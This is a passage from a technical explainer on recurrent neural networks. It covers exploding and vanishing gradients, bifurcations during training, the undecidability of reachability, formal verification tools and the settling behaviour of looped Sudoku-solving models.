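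If the product is huge, the gradient explodes and a single update can move the weights far from where they were. A tiny product makes the gradient vanish, so early time steps contribute almost nothing to the update and the network cannot learn that an early input matters for a late output.

Bengio, Simard and Frasconi described vanishing and exploding gradients in 1994 and analysed them for a single neuron. *On the difficulty of training Recurrent Neural Networks* (Pascanu, Mikolov and Bengio, 2012) extended the analysis to larger networks. If the activation function has a maximum slope of γ, gradients passed back through many time steps must vanish whenever the weight matrix stretches every vector by a factor below 1/γ, which is 1 for tanh and 4 for the sigmoid. Exceeding this limit makes explosion possible but not certain, because neurons on the flat parts of their activation function shrink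 the gradients again.

Pascanu and colleagues showed that crossing a bifurcation is neither necessary nor sufficient for gradients to explode, contrary to Doya's earlier suggestion that it makes them explode. With w fixed at 1.1, moving the tanh neuron's starting state from −0.001 to 0.001 moves its end state from −0.50 to 0.50. An update that pushes a trajectory over a basin border therefore has the same effect as a bifurcation. Conversely, a bifurcation does not affect training if it destroys an attractor that the network's trajectory was never going to reach.

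They also proposed gradient clipping, which shortens the gradient to a set length whenever its length exceeds a threshold, but does not help with vanishing gradients. Their example was a single sigmoid neuron that had to reach 0.7 after 50 steps. Its loss, plotted against weight and bias, has a steep wall. An ordinary update at the wall jumps far across the surrounding valley, and clipping shortens the jump so that it lands nearby.

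### Learning from a chaotic system

The gradient contains the same product of Jacobians that defines the Lyapunov exponent. *On the difficulty of learning chaotic dynamics with RNNs* (Mikhaeil, Monfared and Durstewitz, 2021) uses this to prove that if a network converges to a stable fixed point or cycle, the gradient of the loss at step T stays bounded as T increases. If it converges to a chaotic attractor, the gradient grows without limit for almost every starting state.

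In the chaotic case the exponent λ is positive, so the product of Jacobians grows roughly as e^(λT) along the attractor. Oseledets's theorem extends this to almost all starting states in the basin. The gradient is a sum of terms that contain such products. The published proof shows that one term diverges but does not rule out that other terms cancel it, so the argument that the gradient diverges is less complete than the argument that the product grows.

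The theorem covers standard recurrent networks, piecewise-linear ones, and two common gated designs, LSTM and GRU. It assumes the network already has a chaotic attractor, and its result holds in the limit of ever longer runs. Gradients need not explode at the start of training, when the network may not be chaotic yet. But a network that reproduces a chaotic system must itself be chaotic, so successful training on such a system must end where gradients explode. Designs that rule out positive exponents prevent the explosion, but they also prevent the network from being chaotic.

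Mikhaeil and colleagues' remedy changes the training procedure and leaves the network alone. In teacher forcing, an old technique, the program replaces the network's own state during training with one inferred from the data. This puts the trajectory back on track and also cuts the chain of Jacobians, since the replacement does not depend on earlier states. Forcing at every step would hide the system's slower patterns, so the group forced the network only once every τ steps, with

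τ = ln 2 / λ

The time an error takes to double is τ. The program can estimate the exponent λ from the data before training begins. For example, a λ of 0.017 per step gives a τ of about 41 steps.

The group trained three kinds of network on the Lorenz system (a chaotic model of convection), a chaotic oscillator, and temperature records from a weather station in Jena. They judged each network by the shape of its attractor and the frequencies in its output, not by exact long forecasts. The best forcing intervals agreed well with the formula. For an LSTM on the Lorenz system, an interval of 30 steps worked well, while 5 was too short and 200 too long. If errors double every 30 steps, they grow about a hundredfold over 200 steps.

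Gradient clipping did much worse, even with LSTMs, whose gates are meant to protect gradients. Cutting the data into windows of the right length also failed if each window started from zero or from the network's own last state. Mikhaeil and colleagues therefore attribute the success to both the corrected states and the shorter products.

### Locating the bifurcations

To tell whether a jump in the loss comes from a bifurcation, we need to know the network's fixed points and cycles before and after the jump. *Bifurcations and loss jumps in RNN training* (Eisenmann, Monfared and colleagues, 2023) presents an algorithm that finds these points and cycles exactly in networks built from ReLU units. Such a network is linear as long as the same neurons stay active, so its state space divides into regions with one linear rule each.

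The algorithm, SCYFI, guesses which regions a cycle visits, solves the linear equations for that guess, and checks whether the solution lies in those regions. If it does not, the regions where the solution landed become the next guess. Take a one-neuron network with the rule

z(t+1) = 0.5·z(t) − 2·ReLU(z(t)) + 1

If we first guess that the fixed point is negative, we solve z = 0.5z + 1 and get z = 2. Because this is positive, we next try the positive region, where z = −1.5z + 1 gives z = 0.4. This is a true fixed point, but it repels nearby values because the slope there is −1.5. A search for cycles of length two finds one that alternates between 0.857 and −0.286. The product of the slopes along this cycle is −0.75, so it is stable.

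Checking every combination is infeasible in larger networks, since a 39-step cycle in a network of 20 ReLU units has 2⁷⁸⁰ possible sequences of regions. In tests on two-neuron networks, the number of guesses SCYFI needed grew only about linearly with cycle length. The group proved scaling this good only under conditions that make the network contracting, which leaves just one fixed point to find. In other networks, the algorithm could miss a cycle if it stops too early.

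Eisenmann and colleagues also proved that gradients go to infinity at degenerate transcritical bifurcations, where a fixed point or cycle moves off to infinity. The simplest case is z(t+1) = a·z(t) + 1, whose fixed point is 1/(1−a). The derivative of this fixed point with respect to a is 100 at a = 0.9 and 10,000 at a = 0.99. They linked vanishing gradients to border-collision bifurcations, where a fixed point or cycle meets the border between two regions. At the border, a neuron's ReLU output is zero, so small changes to the weights that carry its output have almost no effect.

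The group then trained a network with 272 parameters to reproduce the voltage of a spiking neuron from a rodent's cortex. The loss jumped steeply several times during training. Shortly before one of these jumps, the network was already producing realistic spikes. Using SCYFI, the group found that an update then caused a degenerate transcritical bifurcation, so the network lost the spiking it had learned and its state diverged toward minus infinity.

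Generalised teacher forcing can prevent this kind of jump. At every training step it mixes the network's own state with the state inferred from the data:

mixed state = (1−α)·(own state) + α·(state from data)

If one step of the network can multiply the difference between two states by at most r, and r is above 1, any α between 1 − 1/r and 1 rules out the degenerate transcritical bifurcation. For r = 1.25, this means an α above 0.2. The network's own state, which has weight 1 − α in the mixture, then has a weight below 0.8. Each step multiplies differences by less than 0.8 × 1.25 = 1, so they shrink. In an experiment with a ten-neuron network learning a simple cycle, an α of 0.1 gave a smooth loss curve, while ordinary training with gradient clipping had several sharp jumps.

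This guarantee holds only while the forcing is on. The same weights can still produce a bifurcation once the network runs without it, so the network's unforced behaviour needs a separate test.

### Sudden learning without a bifurcation

Some sudden changes in the loss are improvements, and recent work has found that some of these involve no bifurcation. Haputhanthri, Storan and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and controlling the geometry of memory organization in RNNs*, trained 40-neuron networks to remember two marked numbers in a sequence and output their sum. One network made little progress for 120 epochs (passes through the training data), and then its accuracy rose abruptly. Just before the rise, its slow points (states where activity hardly changes) had moved into a new arrangement.

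In another run, a similar rearrangement around epoch 800 caused only a brief spike in the loss. Performance did not improve until about epoch 2,500, but the final solution built on the earlier change. A network's dynamics can therefore undergo a major reorganisation while its loss curve stays nearly flat.

In *Ghost mechanism*, Dinc, Cirakman and colleagues (2025) explain how slow points can produce sudden learning. Their model uses the same equation as the simple model of seizure onset, dx/dt = r + x². When r is slightly above 0, just after the fixed points disappear, a trajectory that starts at x = 0 lingers there for a time π/(2√r) before it escapes. They call this slow region a ghost. The task is to keep the output off until time T and on from T to 2T, so the best r makes the escape time equal T, which gives r* = π²/(4T²).

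The loss is almost flat when r is far above r*, then falls steeply as r approaches r*. Below r*/4, the loss is completely flat because the output switches on only after the trial has ended. An update that overshoots into this region stops learning. To avoid that, the learning rate must stay below (3π⁴/32)/T⁵, which is about 9 × 10⁻¹⁰ for T = 100. Doubling the delay T divides this limit by 32.

In successful training r never changes sign, so the sudden drop in the loss happens without a bifurcation. Dinc and colleagues found the same pattern in a network of 100 neurons with restricted connections. At a higher learning rate, that network did cross a bifurcation, and its gradient fell almost to zero. Networks without the restriction also formed ghosts but tolerated higher learning rates.

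A bifurcation can help one task and damage another. Hazelden and Shea-Brown (2026), in *Center-Manifold Reduction of Learning at Bifurcations*, show that near a single bifurcation, almost any change in the weights moves the network's trajectories along the same pattern. If a_m measures how strongly the error in task m aligns with that pattern, and a is the sum of a_m over all tasks, then the loss of task m changes at a rate of about −c·a_m·a, where c is positive. For example, if two tasks have alignments of 3 and −1, the sum is 2, so the first loss falls at a rate of about 6c while the second rises at about 2c.

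One test of the theory used a network that had to reach one of two fixed points from some starting states and a repeating orbit from others. The network learned the fixed points suddenly, around update 8,800, while its error on the orbit rose. The theory mostly predicted which losses would rise and which would fall. It works best when bifurcations are well separated and can fail when several occur close together.

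Bifurcations can also erase memories without a competing task. *Memorisation and forgetting in a learning Hopfield neural network* traces abrupt forgetting to the same bifurcations whether the network is learning a second task or still training on its first. It also criticises earlier demonstrations of bifurcations in learning networks as incomplete and not mathematically rigorous, so the role of bifurcations in large trained networks is less certain than in these small ones.

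### The same product in a deep feedforward network

Gradients can explode or vanish without a feedback loop. A feedforward network with 100 layers, each of which multiplies small differences by 1.1, multiplies them by 13,800 overall, as the tanh neuron does. Eisenmann and colleagues suggest that their analysis of bifurcations may also apply to very deep networks.

A feedforward network has some protection against abrupt changes during training because each layer has its own weights. If 50 layers each multiply their input by 1, raising one layer's factor to 1.01 increases the output by 1%. In a recurrent network, the same change applies at all 50 steps and increases the output by 64%. Gradient descent can still cause a large change in a feedforward network, because it updates all the layers at once and may push them in the same direction.

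In a network with a fixed number of layers, the output changes continuously with the weights, so the loss can be very steep but cannot jump. A recurrent network trained on runs of 50 steps has the same property during those runs, but it may run for much longer after training.

In a short run, a ghost can look like a stable memory. With r set for a delay of 100 in Dinc and colleagues' model, the state is only 0.016 at time 50 but has escaped by time 100.

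## Proving what a recurrent network will do

A test run covers only one starting state and a limited number of steps. Verification tries to prove that the network meets a requirement from every starting state in a region. The requirement must be stated precisely, which can be hard. Nobody can write a formula for "this picture shows a dog", as Bollig points out, but we can require that small changes to a picture leave the network's answer unchanged.

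Many such requirements are questions of reachability, meaning whether any starting state in a region A can lead to a region B of states that should never occur. For an image classifier, A contains all pictures within a small distance of a given one, and B contains all outputs that name the wrong class. For a recurrent network, we must also specify the number of steps allowed, and this limit largely determines how hard the question is.

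### How the deadline changes the problem

In a single pass, a feedforward network with n ReLU neurons is linear as long as the same neurons stay on. For any given on/off pattern, the standard method of linear programming can therefore quickly check whether any start in A with that pattern lands in B. An algorithm can always find the answer by trying every pattern, but there can be up to 2ⁿ patterns, which is more than 10¹⁵ for 50 neurons.

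A "yes" is much easier to check than to find, because anyone who claims that A leads to B can name a starting state, and we can check the claim by running the network once from there. NP is the class of problems whose "yes" answers have short proofs that a computer can check quickly, in time that grows only as a power of the problem's length. The hardest problems in NP are called NP-complete. A fast method for any one of them would give a fast method for all of them, but nobody knows of one.

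Bournez and colleagues studied what happens when the network feeds its output back to itself. Their network is a block of ReLU layers, each at most four neurons wide, that turns four numbers between 0 and 1 into four new ones. They proved that the difficulty of reachability depends on the step limit:

| Step limit | Difficulty | What this means |
|---|---|---|
| Written in unary | NP-complete | A "yes" has a short proof, but no known method is always fast |
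| Written in binary | NEXP-complete | Even checking a "yes" can take exponentially long |
| None | Undecidable | No algorithm can answer every case |

Theorists measure a problem's difficulty by comparing the running time with the length of the problem's description, so the measured difficulty depends on how the step limit is written. Unary notation writes a number as a row of strokes, so a limit of one million steps takes a million symbols, while binary notation needs only 20. Replaying the whole run takes a reasonable time relative to the description's length if the limit is in unary. In binary, each extra digit doubles the run, so a replay can take exponentially longer than reading the description.

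NEXP is the class of problems for which checking a "yes" answer may take time exponential in the size of the problem. Mathematicians have proved that no method solves a NEXP-complete problem quickly in every case, but this is only conjectured for NP-complete problems.

No algorithm can solve every case of an undecidable problem, however long it runs. If A is a single known state and the answer is "yes", running the network will eventually confirm it. If the answer is "no", the network may run forever without repeating a state, and no algorithm can recognise all such cases.

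### A computer in four numbers

Bournez and colleagues proved these results by making the network simulate a Turing machine, a simple mathematical model of a computer. The machine has an unlimited tape divided into cells, each holding a 0 or a 1, a head over one cell, and a finite set of internal states. At each step it reads the cell, and a fixed table determines what it writes, which way the head moves and which state it enters next, based on the current state and the symbol it read. Such a machine can run any computer program, given enough time.

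In 1936, Alan Turing proved that no algorithm can determine, for every machine, whether it will ever halt. If such an algorithm existed, we could write a program that uses it to predict whether the program itself will halt and then does the opposite, making the prediction wrong.

To imitate the machine, the network has to store an unlimited tape in a single number between 0 and 1. Ordinary binary fractions don't work because 0.0111… and 0.1000… are the same number, just as 0.999… equals 1, so two different tapes would have the same code. Reading the first symbol would also require a sudden jump at 0.5, but a ReLU network's output always changes continuously.

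Base 4 solves both problems if we write each 0 on the tape as the digit 1 and each 1 as the digit 3. The word 01 then becomes

1/4 + 3/16 = 7/16

Codes that begin with the digit 1 lie between 1/4 and 1/2, and codes that begin with 3 lie between 3/4 and 1. The gap leaves room for a gradual change from one reading to the other, so two ReLU neurons can read the first digit:

lead(x) = 1 + 8·ReLU(x − 1/2) − 8·ReLU(x − 3/4)

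At x = 7/16, lead(x) is 1, so the first symbol is 0. Computing 4x − lead(x) removes that digit and gives 3/4, the code for the remaining word, 1. To put a digit d on the front of a code x, the network computes (d + x)/4.

The first of the network's four numbers holds the tape to the left of the head, nearest cell first. The second holds the machine's internal state, followed by the tape from the head rightward. Suppose the word on each side is 01 and the machine's table has it write a 1 and move right. Ignoring the internal state, the network removes the first digit of the right-hand code, which leaves 3/4, and puts a 3 on the front of the left-hand code, which becomes (3 + 7/16)/4 = 55/64. The third number is scratch space. Each machine step takes a fixed number of passes through the block, and the size of the block depends on the machine's table but not on how long the machine runs.

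The fourth number handles starting states that do not encode any tape. In practice, region A is usually a solid box, and almost every point in a box has a 0 or a 2 among its base-4 digits and so encodes no tape. From such a point, the network's arithmetic does not simulate the machine, and the network could reach B by accident. The network cannot first convert these points into valid codes, because the valid codes have gaps between them and a continuous function would have to send the whole box to a single code.

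Instead, the network detects invalid digits as they come up. Before it reads a digit, it computes a value that is 0 if the digit is 1 or 3 and positive otherwise, and the fourth number keeps the largest value so far. For example, 1/8 is 0.02 in base 4. Its first digit is 0, so the fourth number rises to 1/2 and can never fall. Region B includes only states whose fourth number is 0, so starting from 1/8 can never count as a "yes".

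If B also requires the machine's final internal state, the network reaches B exactly when the machine halts. An algorithm that could answer every reachability question would therefore solve Turing's halting problem. This holds even if A is a single point, so knowing the weights and the starting state exactly does not help. Some Turing machines can run any other machine's program from their tape. A single network with fixed weights can imitate one of these machines, and no algorithm can predict that network's behaviour from every starting state.

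The tent map never increases a fraction's denominator, but the Turing network divides by 4 whenever it adds a digit to the front of a code. Its denominators can therefore grow without limit, and its states need never repeat.

Hava Siegelmann and Eduardo Sontag introduced the base-4 trick in 1991 and proved that recurrent networks can simulate any Turing machine. When the input goes into the initial state, their construction works only if that state is a valid code, and they did not try to keep the network narrow. Bournez, Cohen and Wurm had already reduced the width to three in 2025, also only for valid codes. The flag for invalid digits is new and lets the proof cover the solid regions that verification tools use.

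Bournez and colleagues show that estimating the lowest value an output can reach, to within any fixed error below 1/4, is just as hard at each of the three levels. Smooth activation functions also do little to make the problem easier. With six neurons per layer and a small tolerance in the definition of B, the problem is NP-complete for tanh and other common functions when the limit is written in unary, and the binary case is still open.

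### Feedforward controllers in a loop

The same problem can arise when a feedforward network controls a machine, called the plant. The network reads the plant's state and sends a command, which changes the state that the network reads next. The network has no internal feedback, but it forms a loop with the plant.

Schilling and Zimmermann (2024) proved in *The Reachability Problem for Neural-Network Control Systems* that reachability is undecidable for these systems even when the plant simply takes the controller's output as its new state. Their controller has three inputs, three outputs, six hidden layers and integer weights, and the system starts from a single known state.

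The proof uses a two-counter machine, a program that stores only two whole numbers, called counters. Each numbered line of the program adds 1 to a counter, subtracts 1 from it unless it is already 0, or jumps to another line if the counter is 0. Whether such a program ever stops is also undecidable. The controller takes the current line number p and the two counters as inputs, and must carry out the instruction on line p in one pass.

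To do this, the network has to recognise the current line. Since p is always a whole number, three ReLU neurons are enough to test whether it equals a given line number ℓ:

a = ReLU(p − ℓ + 1) − 2·ReLU(p − ℓ) + ReLU(p − ℓ − 1)

The value a is 1 when p equals ℓ and 0 otherwise. If line ℓ adds 1 to a counter c, the new value is c + a, which leaves c unchanged when any other line is current. If line ℓ subtracts 1, the new value is ReLU(c − a). If line ℓ is a jump, the network can use ReLU(a − c) to change the line number, because this equals 1 only when line ℓ is current and the counter is 0.

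This network stores its memory in ever larger whole numbers. The network of Bournez and colleagues instead uses ever finer fractions between 0 and 1, which makes it closer to a real plant, whose state usually has physical limits.

Schilling and Zimmermann show that the problem is at least semi-decidable for some kinds of plant, including simple models of adaptive cruise control. If the system can reach B, a systematic search will eventually confirm this, but if the system cannot, the search may never end.

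### How much the proofs say about real networks

Feedforward networks are hard to verify too. Guy Katz and colleagues showed in 2017 that reachability is NP-complete for a single pass through a ReLU network, and Bournez and colleagues show that this is true even at width 4. Verifying a recurrent network with a unary step limit is therefore in the same complexity class as verifying a feedforward network. The loop puts the problem in a harder class only when the limit is exponentially larger than the network's description, or when there is no limit.

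For smooth activation functions, nobody has shown that an exact method exists even for a single pass. *DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem* (Isac, Zohar and colleagues, 2023) proves that an algorithm for verifying every feedforward network with functions such as tanh and the sigmoid exists if and only if there is an algorithm that decides any statement about real numbers built from addition, multiplication, comparison and the exponential function. Alfred Tarski found an algorithm for statements without the exponential function and asked in the 1950s whether one exists for statements that include it. With a small error tolerance, the corresponding reachability problem is NP-complete, as it is for ReLU.

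Another objection is that real computers have finite memory. A network whose state is four 32-bit numbers has at most 2¹²⁸, or about 3 × 10³⁸, possible states. It must eventually repeat a state and then cycle, so in principle an algorithm can decide reachability by running the network until that happens. At a billion steps per second, however, visiting every state would take about 10²² years. If the state has 1,000 such numbers, the number of possible states has 9,633 digits.

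Most trajectories would repeat much sooner than this. If the four-number network moved between its states as if at random, a typical run would repeat after roughly 2⁶⁴ steps, which would still take nearly 600 years. Rounding can also shorten a run drastically, as it does with the tent map. But finite memory alone does not make verification practical. A laptop has finite memory too, but programmers cannot check whether a program will finish by listing every possible state of that memory.

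Finite precision is a bigger problem for the construction. Each removal of a digit multiplies any error by 4, so after k removals an error ε grows to about 4ᵏ·ε. A standard double-precision number has 53 binary digits and can hold only about 26 tape symbols. The theorem also doesn't cover states that are only close to a valid code, so a physical network with four slightly noisy neurons could not act as a general-purpose computer, and a longer tape would need more neurons.

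The proofs also use weights chosen to make the network imitate a computer, and training may never produce anything similar. Bournez and colleagues acknowledge that their worst-case analysis does not by itself explain how verification tools perform on trained networks. They point to the number of unstable neurons, which are on for some starting states in A and off for others. Only these neurons multiply the number of patterns to check, so a network with 10,000 neurons, 20 of them unstable, has at most about a million patterns. Bournez and colleagues also expect, but have not proved, that reachability with a step limit is easier for networks that never increase the distance between two states.

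Undecidability rules out a tool that works on every recurrent network, but a proof about a particular network may still be possible. Several groups have developed tools that look for such proofs.

### Replacing copies with an invariant

The obvious approach is to unroll the recurrent network and give the result to a feedforward verifier. *Verifying Recurrent Neural Networks using Invariant Inference* (Jacoby, Barrett and Katz, 2020) describes this as the only general method available at the time. Unrolling a network with n memory units, the neurons that carry its state, over t steps adds (t−1)·n neurons. For 100 memory units and 50 steps, that is 4,900 more neurons. If all of them were unstable, the verifier would have 2⁴⁹⁰⁰ times as many patterns to check.

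Jacoby and colleagues avoided the copies by using an invariant, a statement that is true at the start and stays true after every step. They illustrate the idea with a network that has one memory unit:

v(t) = ReLU(v(t−1) + u(t)), with v(0) = 0

Suppose every input u(t) is between −3 and 3, and we want to know whether v can reach 16 within five steps. We use the invariant v(t) ≤ 3t. It holds at the start because v(0) = 0. If v(t−1) is at most 3(t−1), one more input can raise it to at most 3(t−1) + 3 = 3t, so the invariant also holds at step t. After five steps v is at most 15, so it cannot reach 16 in that time.

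The argument examines only one general step, so a feedforward verifier can carry it out on a single copy of the network, with the time t as an extra input. The tool, RnnVerify, searches for the invariant by trying bounds that grow in proportion to time. If the slope is too small, the verifier finds a case in which the bound fails, and if it is too large, the bound holds but is too weak to answer the question. With one memory unit, the tool can find a useful slope by repeatedly halving the search range. With several units in a layer, each unit's bound depends on the others, so an optimisation program chooses all the slopes together.

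On a small test network, RnnVerify took 2.5 seconds to check a question about 180 steps, while a tool based on unrolling had not finished after 24 hours. The researchers then trained six networks to recognise speakers and tested whether changing each input number by up to 0.01 could make the runner-up answer overtake the network's original answer, which they treated as correct. They tested 25 inputs on each network, with runs of 2 to 20 steps, making 2,850 questions in total.

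RnnVerify proved that the answer would not change in 1,919 cases, or 67%, and was inconclusive in the rest. The median time was 5.39 seconds and the longest was 95 minutes. Each network had about 220 neurons, but at most 16 were memory units, so most of each network was feedforward. The tool also proved less as runs got longer, because its bounds kept growing while the neurons' real values usually did not.

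### Errors that accumulate over time

Another approach is to calculate a range for every neuron at every step. This is fast, but the ranges can become far too wide. Consider a network without activation functions that rotates its two-number state by 45 degrees at each step:

x(t+1) = (x(t) − y(t))/√2, y(t+1) = (x(t) + y(t))/√2

Suppose x and y both start between −0.01 and 0.01. Rotation does not change a state's distance from the origin, so neither number can exceed about 0.014 in size. But a method that keeps only a separate range for each number has to assume that x and y could both be at the worst ends of their ranges at every step. It therefore widens both ranges by a factor of √2 each time, and after 20 steps it can prove only that the numbers are between −10.24 and 10.24.

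Better tools keep track of how the numbers depend on each other and would get this example right. Their errors come from approximating the activation functions. For instance, if a ReLU neuron's input can be anywhere from −0.04 to 0.09, the tool replaces the bent graph of ReLU with two straight lines, one above and one below. The space between the lines is an error, and a recurrent network feeds that error into the next step.

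Lin and Hong (2026), in *Robustness Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks with Abstraction Refinement*, reduce this error by splitting selected neurons into two cases, one where the neuron's input is positive and one where it is negative. ReLU is a straight line in each case, so the error at that neuron disappears. Each split doubles the number of cases, so their tool first estimates which neurons matter most to the answer. Among these, it starts with the neurons at the earliest steps, because an error there affects every later step.

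In one example network, the correct class is certain to score at least 0.18, but another class might score up to 0.21, so the tool cannot rule out a wrong answer. Splitting one early neuron gives two cases. The correct class scores at least 0.23 and the other at most 0.19 in the first case, and the bounds are 0.27 and 0.17 in the second. The correct class wins in both cases, which proves that the network will choose it.

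Lin and Hong tested the method on networks with 16 to 128 recurrent neurons. In one set of tests they cut small photographs into 8 to 32 pieces and gave the network one piece per step. For each of 50 photographs, they increased the allowed change until the range calculation first failed to prove that the answer would stay the same. They then tried again with splitting. These are the results for the networks with 64 recurrent neurons:

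| Steps | Proofs recovered out of 50, ReLU | Proofs recovered out of 50, tanh |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 32 | 30 |
| 12 | 26 | 15 |
| 24 | 12 | 11 |
| 32 | 12 | 4 |

These numbers count only cases where the simpler method had failed, so they are not overall success rates. Lin and Hong attribute the decline to their limit on the number of splits, because the allowed splits remove a smaller share of the accumulated error in a longer run. In a network with 16 recurrent ReLU neurons, tested on sequences of pen strokes, the number of recovered proofs fell from 20 at 30 steps to 5 at 45 steps. The method also worked on small LSTMs, but only for runs of up to seven steps. Splitting always took longer than the range calculation alone, especially with tanh, where a split reduces the error but does not remove it.

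Verification researchers call a method like this sound but incomplete. Any proof it finds is correct, but it may fail to find one even when the network is safe.

### Exact answers over a few steps

*Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks* (Zhang and Xu, 2026) calculates the exact set of states a recurrent ReLU network can reach, without unrolling the network. It describes the set with two kinds of variables. Some can take any value between −1 and 1. The others can only be −1 or 1, and each unstable neuron adds one of these to record whether it is on or off.

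The main example is a pair of carts connected by springs and dampers. One recurrent network with 4 memory units is trained to imitate the carts, another with 8 is trained to imitate a controller, and the two are connected in a loop. The method calculates every state the combined network could reach at each time step up to the fifth, starting from a small range of positions and speeds. The number of unstable neurons, which could be either on or off depending on the starting state, grew from 3 at the second step to 5, 6 and 9 at the third, fourth and fifth. Nine such neurons allow up to 512 on/off combinations. The method does not copy the network for each time step, but the number of cases still grows with time.

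A user can limit this growth by treating only some unstable neurons exactly and approximating the rest with a simpler shape that is slightly too large. When Zhang and Xu treated two neurons exactly, the resulting sets contained all the true states and some impossible ones. Such a set can still prove safety if it does not touch the unsafe region, but if it does, we still don't know whether the network is safe.

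Zhang and Xu also ran the calculation backward, starting from a chosen unsafe region and finding all the starting states from which the network would enter it at the fifth time step. An engineer could use this to see which starting states to avoid, whereas a failed proof only leaves it unclear whether the network is safe. However, the guarantee applies to the network that imitates the carts, so real carts that move differently may enter the unsafe region from a starting state that the calculation had cleared.

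Zhang and Xu report no run times for this example, and all three groups used different networks and asked different questions, so their results do not show which method is best. An annual competition gives researchers who verify feedforward networks a better basis for comparison. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes the latest one, held in Lisbon. The tools' developers choose their own settings, but every tool receives networks and questions in the same standard formats. The organisers run all the tools on standard cloud hardware and compare their speed and how well they handle larger problems.

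Better tools for verifying feedforward networks also help with recurrent ones. Zhang and Xu use a feedforward method called CROWN to calculate ranges for individual neurons. RnnVerify relies on a feedforward verifier called Marabou, whose checks of proposed invariants took up 85% of RnnVerify's running time.

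## A looped model solving Sudoku

A step limit makes verification easier, but setting one requires knowing how many steps the network needs. A looped model applies the same block of layers repeatedly to its internal state before giving an output, and the number of steps it needs depends on the problem. Small looped models that solve Sudoku puzzles show that this number can be hard to predict, even when the final answer is not in doubt.

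### Refining an answer in a loop

In 2025 Guan Wang and colleagues introduced the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM), which has 27 million parameters. It contains two small networks, one that updates its part of the state often and one that does so rarely. Jolicoeur-Martineau (2025), in *Less is More*, replaced them with a single two-layer network, the Tiny Recursive Model (TRM). It works with three lists of numbers: the puzzle x, the current answer y, and a scratchpad z. One cycle has two parts:

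z ← f(x, y, z), six times

y ← f(y, z), once

A round repeats this cycle three times, and a full run has 16 rounds, for a total of 336 passes through the network. During training, the program decodes y into a grid after each round, compares it with the solution and updates the weights. The next round starts from the latest y and z, so the network learns to improve unfinished answers.

TRM solved 87.4% of the test puzzles in Sudoku-Extreme, a collection of very hard Sudokus, after training on variations of 1,000 puzzles. HRM had solved 55.0%. The Sudoku version of TRM has 5 million parameters, and the version for mazes and visual puzzles has 7 million.

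Much of this success comes from the repetition. Huang, Geng and Kolter (2026), in *Equilibrium Reasoners*, started with a feedforward network and turned it into a looped one:

| Network | Parameters | Training puzzles solved | Test puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 42 different blocks, one pass | 105.6 million | 93.8% | 2.6% |
| 2 blocks, repeated 21 times | 5 million | 94.5% | 32.6% |
| 2 blocks, 16 times as many repeats, trained in rounds | 5 million | 94.9% | 74.7% |

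The first two networks evaluate the same number of blocks per puzzle. Both fit the training puzzles well, but the feedforward network solves almost no new ones.

Huang and colleagues then trained a looped model, called Equilibrium Reasoners, with random starting states and a little noise at each step. They wanted correct answers to become attractors that the model could reach from many starting states. It solved 86.4% of the test puzzles in 16 rounds and 93.0% in 64. When they ran each puzzle from 128 starting states and kept the answer from the run that settled best, the figure rose to 99.8%.

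A looped model also needs a rule for when to stop. TRM uses an extra output that estimates whether the current answer is correct. The Fixed-Point Reasoning Model stops once its state is barely changing (Movahedi, Milovanović and colleagues, 2026, *Fixed-Point Reasoners*).

### When the loop settles on a wrong answer

HRM's training uses a mathematical shortcut that relies on the state reaching a fixed point. Jolicoeur-Martineau pointed out that nothing guarantees this, and that HRM's state was probably still changing when training applied the shortcut. Ren and Liu (2026) found in *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?* that an HRM able to solve very hard puzzles could fail on a Sudoku with a single empty cell. On such easy puzzles, it stayed stable only about 75% of the time. It had been trained only on hard puzzles, and adding partly solved copies of them removed the problem and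 raised accuracy on hard puzzles from 55.0% to 59.9%.

On hard puzzles, HRM's average error falls smoothly from round to round, but its error on a single puzzle drops quickly, stays level for many rounds, and then either falls suddenly to zero or stays where it is. During the level stretch, the model's state often stays near a point that decodes to a wrong grid. Ren and Liu scored grids by counting the extra copies of each digit in every row, column and box. In one example, the wrong point was a shallow local minimum of this count, so the count first rose slightly along the direct path to the solution.

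At some of the points that Ren and Liu describe as attractors, the state stays for the whole run. At others, it stays for a while and then leaves. These are more likely saddle points, because a trained HRM is deterministic, and a deterministic trajectory cannot leave an attractor once it has settled there.

### One puzzle, 40,000 starting states

Lai, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Fractal basins trap latent reasoning*, measured how much such delays depend on the starting state, which is usually arbitrary. They kept the model and the puzzle fixed and varied only the starting state. A Sudoku model's state contains tens of thousands of numbers, too many to map completely, so they took flat slices through the space of possible starting states. Each slice was a 200 by 200 grid of points along two random directions. They ran the model from each point and counted the loops until the decoded answer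 stopped changing.

They did this with four models, each on a different task:

| Model | Task |
|---|---|
| Equilibrium Reasoners | Sudoku-Extreme |
| Fixed-Point Reasoning Model | Finding the shortest path through a 30 × 30 maze |
| Parcae, a looped language model with 140 million parameters | Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle |
| Tiny Recursive Model | ARC-AGI-1, where the model infers a rule for changing a grid from a few examples |

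With the noise in Equilibrium Reasoners switched off, the starting state alone determined each run. Equilibrium Reasoners on mazes and another looped transformer on Countdown gave similar results.

On easy problems, neighbouring starts took about the same number of loops. On hard ones, fast and slow starts formed intricate patterns that revealed more detail when zoomed in. Lai and colleagues call these patterns fractal basins. Nearly all the starts on a map lead to the same answer, so the regions differ in how long the model takes, not in which attractor it reaches.

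To measure how intricate a map is, they divided it into small boxes and calculated the entropy of the settling times in each:

entropy = −Σ p_i·ln p_i

Here p_i is the share of starts in the box with the i-th settling time. The entropy is 0 if every start in a box takes 6 loops, and ln 2, or about 0.69, if half take 6 and half take 15. The basin entropy is the average over all boxes, and it rose strongly with the average number of loops a problem needed. This link may be partly arithmetic, because settling times have little room to vary when a problem takes two or three loops on average.

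Another measure, the uncertainty exponent, describes how the pattern changes with scale. Among pairs of starts a distance ε apart, let f be the fraction with different settling times. If f shrinks in proportion to ε^α, α is the uncertainty exponent. For regions with smooth borders, α is 1, so halving the distance halves f. If α were 0.1, halving f would require a distance 1,024 times smaller, so knowing the start more precisely would hardly improve a forecast of the settling time.

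Some of the models produced true fractals, which stay equally intricate at every scale. Others produced "slim fractals", whose borders become simpler under magnification until they are ordinary curves. In the models with slim fractals, knowing the starting state precisely enough makes the settling time predictable. Lai and colleagues compare these models to a double pendulum with friction, which swings chaotically until it has lost enough energy to come to rest.

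### Near-misses that delay the answer

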